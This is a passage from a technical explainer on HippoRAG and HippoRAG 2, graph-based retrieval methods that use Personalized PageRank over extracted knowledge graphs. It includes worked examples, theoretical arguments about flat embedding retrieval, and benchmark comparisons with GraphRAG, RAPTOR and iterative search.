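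| Parahippocampal regions, which connect the neocortex to the hippocampus | Embedding model | Links phrases with similar meanings | Matches the question's entities to nodes |
| Hippocampus | Knowledge graph, searched with Personalized PageRank | Holds the associations | Spreads from the matched nodes to related ones |

The analogy is loose, since the neocortex stores memories in the theory while HippoRAG keeps its passages in an ordinary file, and readers don't need it to understand or judge the method. One practical similarity is that both the brain and HippoRAG can take in new information by changing only the index. HippoRAG can add a document by adding nodes and edges, without rewriting any summaries.

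### Building the graph

A language model, GPT-3.5 in the 2024 experiments, processes each passage in two steps. It first lists the named entities, then receives the passage again with that list and writes triples. Each triple should contain at least one entity from the list, preferably two, and the model has to replace pronouns with names. Triples can also include general phrases. In the developers' sample prompt, a passage about an Indian radio station yields both (Radio City, located in, India) and (Radio City, is, private FM radio station).

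The triples form the graph, and passages that yield the same phrase share a node. The program also records how many times each phrase occurs in each passage and uses these counts at the end of the search.

The same thing often has several names, so HippoRAG uses an embedding model to compare the phrases in its graph and adds a synonym edge between any two with a cosine similarity above 0.8. GraphRAG instead merges entities with identical names and leaves the rest separate. HippoRAG can connect "Quantum Systems" to "Quantum Systems Inc." while keeping both as separate nodes, and a mistaken synonym edge adds a misleading route through the graph without blending two descriptions into one. However, two different firms both called Quantum Systems still share one node.

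The 2024 system built a graph of 91,729 nodes and 107,448 distinct triples from the 11,656 MuSiQue passages. It added 191,636 synonym edges when it compared phrases with ColBERTv2, an embedding-based search model. The 2025 version used a different embedding model and produced 1,125,951 synonym edges for the same passages, about four fifths of all the edges in its graph. Most connections in both graphs come from similarity between phrases rather than from facts that a language model found in the text.

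### From the question to the seed nodes

HippoRAG's standard example is the question "Which Stanford professor works on the neuroscience of Alzheimer's?" The language model extracts "Stanford" and "Alzheimer's". The embedding model compares each term with every node in the graph, and the closest node to each becomes a seed node, where the search starts.

All seeds begin with equal weight. The program then multiplies each weight by the node's specificity:

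$$s_i=\frac{1}{|P_i|}$$

*P_i* is the set of passages from which the model extracted node *i*. A phrase found in two passages gets a weight of 1/2 and one found in 200 gets 1/200, so rare phrases count for more. BM25's IDF weight also favors rare terms, but it requires the total number of passages. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues avoided that total because a brain would have to consult every memory to obtain it, whereas each node can store the number of its own passages.

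### Personalized PageRank

PageRank scores web pages by imagining a surfer who follows links at random and occasionally jumps to a random page. Pages that the surfer visits often get high scores. In the personalized version, as *TPA* (2017) explains, the surfer can jump only to chosen nodes, so the scores measure closeness to those nodes instead of general importance. The developers cite Taher Haveliwala's *Topic-Sensitive PageRank* (2002), which calculated separate scores for each of several topics in advance. HippoRAG does the calculation afresh for each question:

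$$\boldsymbol{\pi}=c\,\mathbf{r}+(1-c)\,W^{\top}\boldsymbol{\pi}$$

Here **π** lists the scores of all nodes, which add up to 1. The vector **r** holds the seeds' weights, scaled to add up to 1, with zeros for all other nodes. *W_ij* is the probability that a walk at node *i* moves next to node *j*. If node *i* has four equally weighted edges, the probability is 1/4 for each neighbour. The constant *c* is the probability of restarting at a seed, which HippoRAG sets to 0.5. A node's score is its share of the restarts plus the score it receives from its neighbours. Since **π** appears on both sides, a program can start from a guess and apply the equation repeatedly until the scores barely change.

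The HippoRAG paper uses "damping factor" for the probability of restarting, while *Breaking the Static Graph* (2026) uses it for the probability of continuing. The two definitions are equivalent at 0.5.

A graph with five nodes is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose there are four short passages, each yielding one link:

- Thomas works at Stanford.
- Thomas studies Alzheimer's.
- Baker works at Stanford.
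- Cole studies Alzheimer's.

Stanford and Alzheimer's are the seeds, and each starts with a weight of 1/2. Each appears in two passages, so specificity doesn't change these weights. The triples run from people to places and topics, so the walk must be able to cross edges in both directions. The two seeds have the same score, *s*, by symmetry. Thomas's score is *t*, and Baker and Cole share the score *b*.

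Each seed divides what it passes on between two neighbours. Thomas receives from both seeds, while Baker receives only from Stanford:

$$t=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{s}{2}+\tfrac{s}{2}\right)=\tfrac{s}{2},\qquad b=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{s}{2}=\tfrac{s}{4}$$

Stanford gets half of its restart weight, plus half of what its neighbours send. Thomas has two neighbours and sends Stanford half his score. Baker has one neighbour and sends everything:

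$$s=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{t}{2}+b\right)=\tfrac14+\tfrac{s}{4}$$

This gives *s* = 1/3, *t* = 1/6 and *b* = 1/12. Two seeds at 1/3, Thomas at 1/6 and two others at 1/12 add up to 1, as they should.

To rank the passages, HippoRAG adds up the scores of the nodes in each one, counting a node once for each time it appears there. Both passages about Thomas get 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. The passages about Baker and Cole get 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12. Flat retrieval would probably score all four about the same, because each matches only one half of the question. The graph search ranks both of Thomas's passages highest because he is the only person the walk reaches from both seeds.

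Thomas scores twice as high as Baker, but his passages score only a fifth higher than Baker's, because the seed's score makes up most of each total. Unlike BM25, the sum doesn't correct for passage length or repetition, so if Baker's passage mentioned Stanford twice, it would score 2/3 + 1/12 = 3/4 and rank first.

Specificity can also change the order. Suppose two more people study Alzheimer's, so that "Alzheimer's" appears in four passages and "Stanford" still appears in two. The seed weights become 1/4 for Alzheimer's and 1/2 for Stanford, or 1/3 and 2/3 after scaling.

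| Passage | Score with equal seeds | Score with specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas studies Alzheimer's | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Thomas works at Stanford | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Baker works at Stanford | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Each other Alzheimer's passage | 0.39 | 0.28 |

When the seeds have equal weight, Thomas's two passages rank first and second. Weighting the seeds by specificity moves Baker above one of them, because it raises everything near the rarer seed, including people unconnected to the other seed. Specificity improved retrieval on average in the developers' tests. The example suggests that it helps most when the rare phrase alone is a good guide to the answer, and less when the answer must be connected to both phrases.

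### How far the walk goes

*Efficient Algorithms for Personalized PageRank* (2015) gives an equivalent definition that makes the effect of the restart probability easier to see. A walk starts at a seed and stops with probability *c* before each step. A node's score is the probability that the walk stops there. With *c* = 0.5, half of all walks stop before leaving the seed, a quarter after one step, an eighth after two and a sixteenth after three. The average walk takes one step. The remaining probability also divides among the neighbours at each step, so a passage several hops away receives very little unless many routes lead to it.

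The developers distinguish two kinds of multi-hop question. In a path-following question, each fact leads to the next, as when a footballer's birthplace leads to a district. In a path-finding question, such as the one about Stanford, there are many possible routes, and the answer lies where two of them meet. On the real version of the Stanford question, HippoRAG ranked the neuroscientist Thomas Südhof first, while ColBERTv2 and IRCoT both returned three other professors. The developers built this case and the paper's three others like it by hand around known answers, so the cases illustrate what the method can do but don't show how often it succeeds.

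HippoRAG's worked example of path-following is the question "In which district was Alhandra born?" One passage says that Alhandra, a Portuguese footballer, was born in Vila Franca de Xira, and another places that town in the Lisbon District. From its only seed, "Alhandra", the walk reaches the town through the triple (Alhandra, born in, Vila Franca de Xira), and the two needed passages rank first and second. The next three are about Portugal, the Huguenots and East Timor, probably because "Portuguese" is another of Alhandra's neighbours and those passages use the word repeatedly. The walk ignores relation labels, so a question about a birthplace also spreads probability to the nationality.

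### What entities leave out

HippoRAG searches using only the entities it extracts from a question. For "When was one internet browser's version of Windows 8 made accessible?", the model extracted "Windows 8" and left out the browser. Another question asks about an undertaking that involved the person who discovered that each element has its own number of protons. The search started only from "protons" and returned passages on uranium, chemical elements and the history of nuclear weapons. ColBERTv2 compared the whole question with each passage and found the ones on atomic number and atomic theory.

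Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues call this the concept-context tradeoff. Ignoring context sometimes helps, as with a question that asks whose father was a navigator who explored the east coast of the region where Sergio Villanueva was later born. ColBERTv2 returned passages about Spanish navigators, while HippoRAG found the passage on Villanueva, who is a boxer. But when the entities are as general as "protons", most of the information is in the rest of the question.

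The first remedy was to average HippoRAG's passage scores with those of ordinary embedding search when an entity in the question had no close match in the graph. This improved results on some question sets and worsened them on others. It also kept the two searches separate, so the graph search could not follow links from passages that embedding search found.

### What HippoRAG 2 changed

The 2025 version, from Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, adds each passage to the graph as a node, with an edge labelled "contains" to every phrase the model extracted from it. The walk visits and scores passages directly, so the program no longer adds up phrase scores at the end. Repeating a name shouldn't raise a passage's score, since one edge joins the passage to each phrase however often the phrase occurs. The new edges also connect passages without relying on triples. If two passages both contain "Montebello",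 a walk can go from one to the other through that phrase, even if the language model never extracted a relation between Montebello and anything else.

The search then runs in five steps:

1. The embedding model compares the whole question with every triple and takes the five closest.
2. A language model reads the question and those triples and removes the irrelevant ones, keeping at most four.
3. If no triples are left, the program returns the top passages from ordinary vector retrieval and stops.
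4. Otherwise, up to five phrases from the remaining triples become seeds, and so does every passage in the collection, at a much lower weight.
5. Personalized PageRank runs with the same restart probability of 0.5, and the highest-scoring passages go to the reader.

Matching the question to triples addresses the loss of context, because a triple includes a relation and a phrase such as "protons" does not. A question about where someone was born can therefore match (Erik Hort, born in, Montebello) better than (Erik Hort, is a, soccer player). The developers also considered matching the whole question to single phrases. They attribute the poor results to the difference in scale between a whole question and a short phrase.

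The filter removes triples that resemble the question but don't help answer it. Its prompt includes the question "When is the director of film The Ancestor's birthday?" with five candidate triples. Four give the birthdays of other directors. Only the fifth is worth keeping, because it names the film's director, Guido Brignone, and so leads to the passage with his birthday. Embedding similarity can't reliably make this distinction. The step is called recognition memory, after the psychological term for recognizing something when one sees it, as opposed to recalling it unaided. Its prompt was tuned with an automatic optimizer.

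The filter can also discard something useful. When it discards everything, HippoRAG 2 falls back to flat retrieval for that question. This limits the damage on simple questions, where flat retrieval does well, but it also means the graph contributes nothing on some questions in any test.

### How much the passage seeds weigh

Each phrase seed's weight is the average similarity score of the remaining triples that contain it. Each passage's weight is its similarity to the question multiplied by 0.05. The developers chose that factor after trying five values between 0.01 and 0.5 on questions from MuSiQue and Natural Questions. They use all passages as seeds, rather than just the best few, because this worked better for finding later passages in a multi-hop chain.

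Passages can have more than 5% of the influence despite their factor of 0.05. In the developers' example for the Erik Hort question, the three phrase seeds have a total weight of about 2.98, and the best passage has a weight of 0.05. But the MuSiQue collection has 11,656 passages, which together outweigh the phrases if their average weight is above 0.00026, about half a percent of the best passage's weight. Most restarts therefore probably begin at a passage. Each phrase seed still has about twenty times the weight of the best passage, so the phrases strongly favor nodes near the matched facts, while the passages add a weak preference across the collection for text that resembles the question.

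### The Erik Hort question, step by step

HippoRAG 2 uses NV-Embed-v2, the same embedding model that failed on its own with "What county is Erik Hort's birthplace a part of?" The five triples closest to the question were the five extracted from the passage on Hort. The filter kept the two about his birthplace, and they supplied three phrase seeds. The starting weights were:

| Seed | Type | Weight |
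|---|---|---|
| Montebello | Phrase | 1.0 |
| Erik Hort | Phrase | 0.995 |
| New York | Phrase | 0.989 |
| Erik Hort | Passage | 0.05 |
| Horton Park (Saint Paul, Minnesota) | Passage | 0.031 |
| Hertfordshire | Passage | 0.028 |

The remaining passages had smaller weights. After the walk, the five highest-ranked passages were those on Erik Hort, Horton Park, Montebello, Hertfordshire and Hull County in Quebec. The Montebello passage describes it as a village "in the town of Ramapo, Rockland County, New York". This passage ranked third after the walk but had not been in the top three in flat retrieval. A reader given the five passages therefore had both of the facts it needed.

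HippoRAG 2 matched the triple about Erik Hort's birthplace, which made the village of Montebello a seed before the walk began. From there the walk needed only one step, along a "contains" edge, to reach the right passage. In the original HippoRAG, the only seed would have been Hort. Half of all walks would have left him, and a fifth of those would have gone to Montebello, because he has five neighbours in the extracted triples. That is one walk in ten, or fewer if synonym edges drew some of them away.

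A question with a longer chain would depend much more on the walk. Suppose someone asked for the largest town in the county where Hort was born, and the answer was in a passage about Rockland County. The closest triples would probably still be about Hort, so the walk would have to go from Montebello to Rockland County and then to the passage, and only a quarter of walks take a second step.

The Horton Park passage stayed in second place although it has nothing to do with the question, presumably because the park's name looks like Hort's and the passage had the second-highest starting weight. "New York" began with almost the same weight as "Montebello", though it is far less useful for finding the answer. PageRank partly corrects for this, because a phrase that occurs in many passages divides its probability among all of them.

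### Original passages instead of summaries

GraphRAG and LightRAG add model-written text to the material a search can return, while HippoRAG uses its graph only to rank passages. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues argue that this keeps model-generated errors away from the model that answers the question, and they blame such errors for the other two systems' weaker results on factual questions.

In the NeoChip example, GraphRAG's extraction added an end date and dropped the analysts' warning. HippoRAG's model could make both mistakes when writing its triples, but the reader would still get the original passage. Extraction errors in HippoRAG instead cause retrieval to miss a passage or rank the wrong one too high. HippoRAG 2 has another way to find a missed passage, because it also uses every passage as a seed.

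The same choice makes HippoRAG poorly suited to whole-corpus questions. A question like "What are the main themes?" contains no entity for the original system to use as a seed. In HippoRAG 2, the filter might well reject every triple as irrelevant, and the system would then return the same few passages as flat retrieval.

GraphRAG and HippoRAG both run a language model over every passage to build the index, but HippoRAG doesn't go on to write descriptions or reports. For each question, the original HippoRAG makes one short model call to extract entities, and HippoRAG 2 makes one to filter triples. A single search can replace several rounds of IRCoT or serve as the search step inside it, and the developers tried both.

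### Successors in 2026

In both versions of HippoRAG, the probability of moving from one node to another does not depend on the question. *Breaking the Static Graph* keeps HippoRAG 2's graph but adjusts the edge weights to each question, so that edges about birthplaces can get more weight when the question is about a birthplace. *Read the Route*, published in October 2026, lets the reader model reset both the starting points and the edge weights over several rounds, which makes it partly an iterative method.

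Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CodaRAG*, depart further from the original HippoRAG. They object that it uses its graph only to score passages and never assembles them into a connected chain of evidence. When two entities have similar embeddings, CodaRAG has a language model decide whether to merge them, so that "Google" and "Google Inc." become one node instead of two joined by a synonym edge. The system then searches the graph in three ways. It collects close neighbours whose content resembles the question, and it runs Personalized PageRank with a restart probability of only 0.15, so that the average walk takes between five and six steps. It also looks for entities with a similar position in the graph, so a question about Apple's iPhone might bring in Samsung. A language model removes unhelpful results, and the model that answers the question receives the remaining entities and relations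 with their source passages.

On GraphRAG-Bench, a set of questions designed for graph-based retrieval, Li and colleagues report recall 7 to 10 points higher than HippoRAG 2's and answers 3 to 11 points more accurate on factual, reasoning and creative questions. HippoRAG 2's answers were more accurate on summary questions in both halves of the test. The medical half had only 50 questions of each type.

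## Theoretical arguments for and against a graph index

The case for a graph index rests on a weakness of flat retrieval, which scores each passage independently of the others. The second passage needed to answer a multi-hop question may have almost nothing in common with the question, so it can rank low however good the embeddings are.

### Scoring each passage alone

The first premise is true by design, and it holds for BM25 and cross-encoder rerankers as well as for embedding search.

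Suppose the passage about Erik Hort had given his birthplace as Scarsdale, in Westchester County, instead of Montebello. The question and the passages about the two villages would be the same, so a flat index would give both villages the same scores as before, even though the correct passage had changed. No scoring method of this kind can rank the right village first in both cases. A model that had learned Hort's birthplace in training could place the question near Montebello, but that doesn't help with new or private documents. In a graph, the edge from Hort would lead to Scarsdale instead of Montebello, so a walk from Hort would go to the right village.

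### How often the second passage looks unrelated

In *Verification Without Sufficiency*, Kumar (2026) measured how well embedding similarity separates needed paragraphs from irrelevant ones. The score is the probability that a needed paragraph ranks above an irrelevant one, so 0.5 is chance. Comparison questions name both of their subjects, while bridge and compositional questions leave one unnamed.

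| Questions | Needed paragraph without the answer | Needed paragraph with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, comparison | 0.969 | 0.972 |
| HotpotQA, bridge | 0.927 | 0.796 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, comparison | 0.976 | 0.974 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, compositional | 0.979 | 0.708 |

The gap appears only when the question leaves out an entity, and on HotpotQA it was similar for three embedding models. On MuSiQue, the overall score fell from 0.819 for two-hop questions to 0.677 for four-hop ones. Kumar ranked only the 10 or 20 paragraphs supplied with each question. In a search over thousands of passages, many more wrong ones could rank above the right one. *Association Is Not Similarity* (2026) lists second passages that embedding search ranked 49th, 65th and 90th. According to *DeFT-RAG* (2026), ordinary retrieval finds every needed passage for only 7% of MuSiQue's three-hop questions.

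Many questions labelled multi-hop don't have this problem, though. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) examined 100 HotpotQA bridge questions and found that only 27 needed more than one hop. Another 26 could be answered using only part of the question. Others were easy only because the supplied paragraphs contained just one plausible answer, as with the Vonnegut question. That shortcut would disappear in a large collection, but the 26 questions would stay easy.

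### Replies that need no graph

One reply is that better embeddings will close the gap. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) separated two possible causes of poor retrieval, the positions of the documents and the model that turns a question into a vector. For each question in 20 datasets, the paper used the known answers to calculate a question vector to rank the right documents first. These vectors achieved at least 95% recall on nearly all the datasets, while real embedding models rarely exceeded 50%.

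Training on each dataset's own questions did not solve the problem. On BRIGHT, a set of questions that require reasoning, one large embedding model had 98% recall on its training questions but 25% on new ones. Wikum and colleagues also construct a task that a small network can perform perfectly but a broad class of training methods cannot learn in any practical amount of time. For the Hort question, a vector near both passages probably exists, but finding it requires knowing where Hort was born.

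A second search avoids this difficulty because the system has already read the first passage. *BridgeRAG* (Bacellar, 2026) retrieves passages with NV-Embed-v2, the embedding model in HippoRAG 2, and has a language model read the best one. The language model writes three follow-up queries and names two entities to search for, then scores up to 20 candidate passages using both the question and the first passage.

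This system's recall@5 was 81.5 on MuSiQue and 95.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 74.7 and 90.4 for HippoRAG 2. The margin on MuSiQue is less certain because the HippoRAG 2 figures come from its own paper, and Bacellar describes a MuSiQue collection of about 21,000 passages while HippoRAG's developers describe one of 11,656. The method needs three model calls per question, compared with one for HippoRAG 2, but builds no graph.

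The follow-up query has to use what the first search found. Kumar had a model check whether passages from later hops supported an answer. The model scored 0.546 at separating good passages from bad when given the original question, which is close to chance, and 0.840 when given MuSiQue's own sub-question. When a small language model wrote the sub-question, the score was 0.637 if that model had read the top paragraph and 0.533 if it hadn't.

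Independent scoring is therefore a valid objection to a single flat search, but it doesn't prove that a graph is necessary. Building a graph moves the work of connecting passages from question time to indexing time.

### Following one path or finding one among many

The stronger argument for a graph is about path-finding questions, where a model searching step by step has many possible next steps. On a path-following question it has only one, such as looking up Montebello after reading that Hort was born there. But when it looks for the Stanford professor who works on Alzheimer's, its first search may return only ten of the thousands of Stanford professors. Their passages may not show which professor to look up next, and the right one may not be among the ten.

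In one hand-built case from Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, the task is to find a war film, based on a non-fiction book, by a director famous for science fiction and crime films. IRCoT, the step-by-step method, named Ridley Scott and Denis Villeneuve, mostly from its language model's existing knowledge. It reached its step limit before finding Scott's *Black Hawk Down*, which HippoRAG ranked fourth.

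Blum, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Prior Knowledge Makes It Possible*, model the general problem as finding a route between two entities in a network of facts, where each search returns a random neighbour of one entity. If every entity is linked to every other but the searcher knows none of the links in advance, the number of searches needed grows with the square root of the number of entities. With a million entities, it would take on the order of a thousand searches to find a route between two of them, even though they are directly linked, because random searches from both ends must happen to reach the same entity, as in the birthday paradox. If the searcher already knows enough of the links, the average number of searches needed is small and does not grow with the number of entities.

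In the model used by Blum and colleagues, this prior knowledge is what a language model learned in training. A graph index could supply it for documents that were not in the training data. But real search engines, as Blum and colleagues acknowledge, return similar text instead of random neighbours, so a query that mentions both Stanford and Alzheimer's should do much better than chance. The result explains why finding a path can be hard, but it doesn't predict how many searches a real system needs.

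Personalized PageRank avoids guessing because it spreads from both ends at once, but its advantage shrinks as the number of candidates grows. In the earlier example of Thomas and Baker, if Stanford and Alzheimer's each link to *N* people and only Thomas is linked to both, his node scores 1/(3*N*) and everyone else's scores 1/(6*N*). His score is twice as high for any *N*. But the original HippoRAG also adds the seed's score of 1/3 to each passage, so Thomas's passages score only 20% higher than Baker's when *N* is 2. When *N* is 1,000, they score only 0.05% higher, and almost any extra phrase in Baker's passage could reverse the order. HippoRAG 2 no longer adds up phrase scores in this way.

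### The limit on embedding dimension

A separate argument concerns the length of the vectors. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider *n* documents and vectors of length 1 with *d* numbers each. Suppose that for every possible set of *k* documents, some question vector scores each document in the set at least 2*γ* higher than every document outside it. Then

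$$d\ge\frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

The proof uses the fact that question vectors for two different sets must lie at least 2*γ* apart, and a space of *d* dimensions can hold only a limited number of vectors that far apart. With *γ* = 0.1 and a million documents, the minimum is 12 dimensions for sets of two documents, 52 for sets of ten and 3,296 for sets of a thousand. Large embedding models have about 4,096 dimensions.

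The researchers also built a dataset called LIMIT, with 50,000 short documents listing what invented people like and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?", each answered by two documents. The embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the right documents in their top 100, while BM25 was close to perfect. Replacing the words in a 46-document version with synonyms reduced BM25's score by almost 90%.

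The theorem doesn't explain all of these failures. Weller and colleagues found that vectors of only 12 numbers could represent the 46-document version when optimized directly, yet models with far longer vectors still failed. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026), Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues prove that a dimension proportional to *k* log *n* is enough for nearly the best possible margin. Squaring the number of documents only doubles that requirement. Multi-hop questions usually need two to four passages, and a real collection has to support only a small fraction of all possible sets of passages. Vector length is therefore unlikely to have kept Montebello out of the top three.

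The theorem doesn't apply to graph retrieval with Personalized PageRank, which doesn't rank passages by comparing two short vectors. It starts from a list of weights with one entry per node, and a graph can have tens of thousands of nodes. For "Who likes apples?", the embedding model would only need to find the node "apples", and edges would lead from there to both people if the extraction had recorded those edges.

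BM25 avoids this limit in a similar way, since its vectors have an entry for every word. So do multi-vector models, which store one vector per word or word piece and match them separately. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) notes that earlier work had left open whether one long vector could replace many short ones. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) describes collections for which a single vector would have to be exponentially long. However, multi-vector models still score each passage on its own, so they would fail the Scarsdale test as ordinary embeddings do.

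### PageRank and the successor representation

Millidge (2025), in *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations*, connects HippoRAG's search to a theory of how animals find their way around. The successor representation, an idea from reinforcement learning, is a table of how often an animal starting in one place should expect to visit each other place, with later visits counting for less. Some neuroscientists think the hippocampus stores such a table. In the notation used earlier for HippoRAG, where *c* is the restart probability and *W* holds the probabilities of moving between nodes, the table *M* and the PageRank scores are

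$$M=I+(1-c)W+(1-c)^2W^2+\dots=\left(I-(1-c)W\right)^{-1},\qquad \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}=c\,\mathbf{r}^{\top}M$$

On a one-way corridor with *c* = 0.5, the discounted visits to the first three places are 1, 1/2 and 1/4. Multiplying by *c* gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which are the stopping probabilities of the PageRank walk described earlier.

Millidge also compares the seeds to rewards. That comparison requires reversing the walk, because value spreads backward from a reward to the places that lead to it, while PageRank spreads probability forward from the seeds.

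The equivalence makes HippoRAG's analogy less arbitrary, since the algorithm it assigned to the hippocampus matches one that neuroscientists had proposed for a different hippocampal function. But the equivalence is mathematical and provides no new evidence about brains. Millidge notes that researchers still dispute whether the hippocampus uses successor representations, and that its memory retrieval may be a simpler, single-step lookup. The equivalence also doesn't show that HippoRAG answers questions well. The same formula can rank well or badly depending on the graph, and HippoRAG builds its graph differently from the brain, by having a language model extract triples from Wikipedia.

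### Lost facts and broken chains

Extraction is the weak point in the case for a graph, because a walk cannot follow an edge that the language model never recorded. One MuSiQue passage says that Jefferson Davis fought in the Mexican–American War (1846–1848), but GPT-3.5 left out the war's dates, which were needed to answer a question in the dataset. In a small test on 20 passages, it recovered 55% of the triples the HippoRAG researchers had listed.

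Such losses compound along a chain. If the model captures each link 80% of the time, independently of the others, it captures all of a two-link chain 64% of the time, a three-link chain 51% of the time and a four-link chain 41% of the time. At 55% per link, it captures all of a three-link chain only 17% of the time. Real losses aren't independent, since the model can miss several facts in one confusing passage. With 80% per link and any pattern of dependence, it captures all of a three-link chain between 40% and 80% of the time.

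Missing links do less damage when there is more than one route to the answer. As Blum and colleagues point out, if two independent routes are each intact with probability 0.51, at least one is intact 76% of the time. HippoRAG also needs fewer links than a question has hops. For the Hort question, it needs the triple about his birthplace and the phrase "Montebello" in the second passage. It doesn't need a triple about Rockland County because the language model answers from the original text, whereas a system that answers from extracted facts alone needs every link.

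A chain can also break after extraction. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues examined 100 of HippoRAG's errors on MuSiQue and attributed 28 to extraction, 48 to the step that picks entities out of the question and 24 to the graph search.

Step-by-step search has a similar problem, since every search has to succeed. But a model that gets poor results can try different words, while a missing edge stays missing until someone rebuilds the index. Even a graph with missing edges may do better than a single flat search. A three-link chain has a 17% chance of being intact, while ordinary retrieval found every passage for 7% of three-hop questions. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the walk may not rank a chain's passages near the top even when the chain is intact.

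Theory cannot determine how many user questions depend on a bridge entity they don't name, how many of the needed links current models extract, or how often the reader model can answer without retrieval. The same graph could do worse than flat retrieval on mostly single-hop questions and better on questions that require chaining facts, and both results would be consistent with these theorems.

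## What HippoRAG's developers measured

HippoRAG's developers tested their system in two papers. In the 2024 paper, it found more of the needed passages than the best flat index on two of three question sets. In the 2025 paper, they compared the same system with a stronger flat index, and it gave worse answers on five of seven sets. They built HippoRAG 2 to try to close that gap.

### The 2024 test

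Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues drew 1,000 questions each from MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA. GPT-3.5 extracted the triples and answered the questions using the top five passages. The strongest baseline without a graph was ColBERTv2, the same embedding model that HippoRAG used to match names.

| | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@5, ColBERTv2 | 49.2 | 68.2 | 79.3 |
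| Recall@5, HippoRAG | 51.9 | 89.1 | 77.7 |
| Questions with every needed passage in the top five (%), ColBERTv2 | 16.1 | 37.1 | 59.0 |
| Questions with every needed passage in the top five (%), HippoRAG | 22.4 | 75.7 | 57.9 |
| F1, no retrieval | 24.1 | 39.6 | 42.8 |
| F1, ColBERTv2 | 26.4 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| F1, HippoRAG | 29.8 | 59.5 | 55.0 |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, HippoRAG doubled the number of questions for which all the needed passages were retrieved, and F1 rose by 16 points. On MuSiQue, it raised that number from 161 to 224 out of 1,000. More than three quarters of the MuSiQue questions were still missing at least one needed passage, which helps explain why F1 there was less than six points above GPT-3.5's score with no documents.

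HippoRAG did slightly worse than ColBERTv2 on HotpotQA. The developers attribute this to HippoRAG's neglect of context and to the dataset, which requires little joining of facts. They found that HotpotQA's irrelevant passages were generally not much more similar to the question than the least similar needed passage, so ordinary similarity search had few convincing wrong passages to choose from. When they averaged in ColBERTv2's scores on some questions, recall@5 on HotpotQA rose to 80.0, just above ColBERTv2 alone.

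IRCoT, which searches repeatedly without a graph, was a stronger competitor. It used ColBERTv2 as its search engine and ran for up to four rounds on MuSiQue and two on the other sets. Its F1 scores of 30.5 on MuSiQue and 58.4 on HotpotQA were above those of HippoRAG's single search, but it reached only 45.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. IRCoT with HippoRAG as its search engine had the best scores on all three sets (33.3 on MuSiQue, 62.7 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 59.2 on HotpotQA), so in this test the graph helped even a system that could search again.

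### A stronger flat index

For the 2025 paper, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues replaced ColBERTv2 with three embedding models of about seven billion parameters each, of which NV-Embed-v2 performed best. They also rebuilt the original HippoRAG with NV-Embed-v2 and a newer extraction model, Llama-3.3-70B.

| Recall@5 | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, ColBERTv2 (2024) | 49.2 | 68.2 | 79.3 |
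| Flat, NV-Embed-v2 (2025) | 69.7 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| HippoRAG with ColBERTv2 (2024) | 51.9 | 89.1 | 77.7 |
| HippoRAG with NV-Embed-v2 (2025) | 53.2 | 90.4 | 77.3 |
| HippoRAG 2 with NV-Embed-v2 (2025) | 74.7 | 90.4 | 96.3 |

The new embedding model added 20 points to flat retrieval on MuSiQue but only about one point to the original HippoRAG, which went from leading by 2.7 points to trailing by 16.5. A likely reason is that the original HippoRAG uses its embedding model only to compare short names, so it gains little from a model that represents whole questions and passages better. It stayed ahead of flat retrieval only on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

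This reversal is a reason to discount any reported gain over BM25 or an older embedding model. The flat index is the easiest part of the comparison to upgrade, and the same upgrade may not help a graph system.

### HippoRAG 2 on seven datasets

The 2025 test used 1,000 questions from each of five datasets: Natural Questions, PopQA and the three multi-hop sets. It added two smaller ones. LV-Eval contributed 124 multi-hop questions whose makers had replaced keywords and phrases so that models could rely less on what they had memorized. NarrativeQA contributed 293 questions about ten long documents, which require a grasp of a whole story. Every system used NV-Embed-v2 for embeddings, Llama-3.3-70B for any extraction or summarizing, and the same Llama model as reader. Differences between systems therefore come from the methods and their settings rather than from better models. The F1 scores were:

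| | No retrieval | NV-Embed-v2 | RAPTOR | GraphRAG | HippoRAG | HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 54.9 | 61.9 | 50.7 | 46.9 | 55.3 | 63.3 |
| PopQA | 32.5 | 55.7 | 56.2 | 48.1 | 55.9 | 56.2 |
| MuSiQue | 26.1 | 45.7 | 28.9 | 38.5 | 35.1 | 48.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 42.8 | 61.5 | 52.1 | 58.6 | 71.8 | 71.0 |
| HotpotQA | 47.3 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 68.6 | 63.5 | 75.5 |
| LV-Eval | 6.0 | 9.8 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 8.4 | 12.9 |
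| NarrativeQA | 12.9 | 25.7 | 21.4 | 23.0 | 16.3 | 25.9 |

RAPTOR, GraphRAG and the original HippoRAG scored below the flat index in 17 of 21 comparisons. RAPTOR's largest loss was 17 points, on MuSiQue, and GraphRAG's was 15 points, on Natural Questions. On Natural Questions, RAPTOR and GraphRAG also scored below Llama answering from memory, so the material they supplied made its answers worse overall. The developers also tested LightRAG, but its average of 6.6, compared with 38.4 for no retrieval, is so low that it needs checking against other studies.

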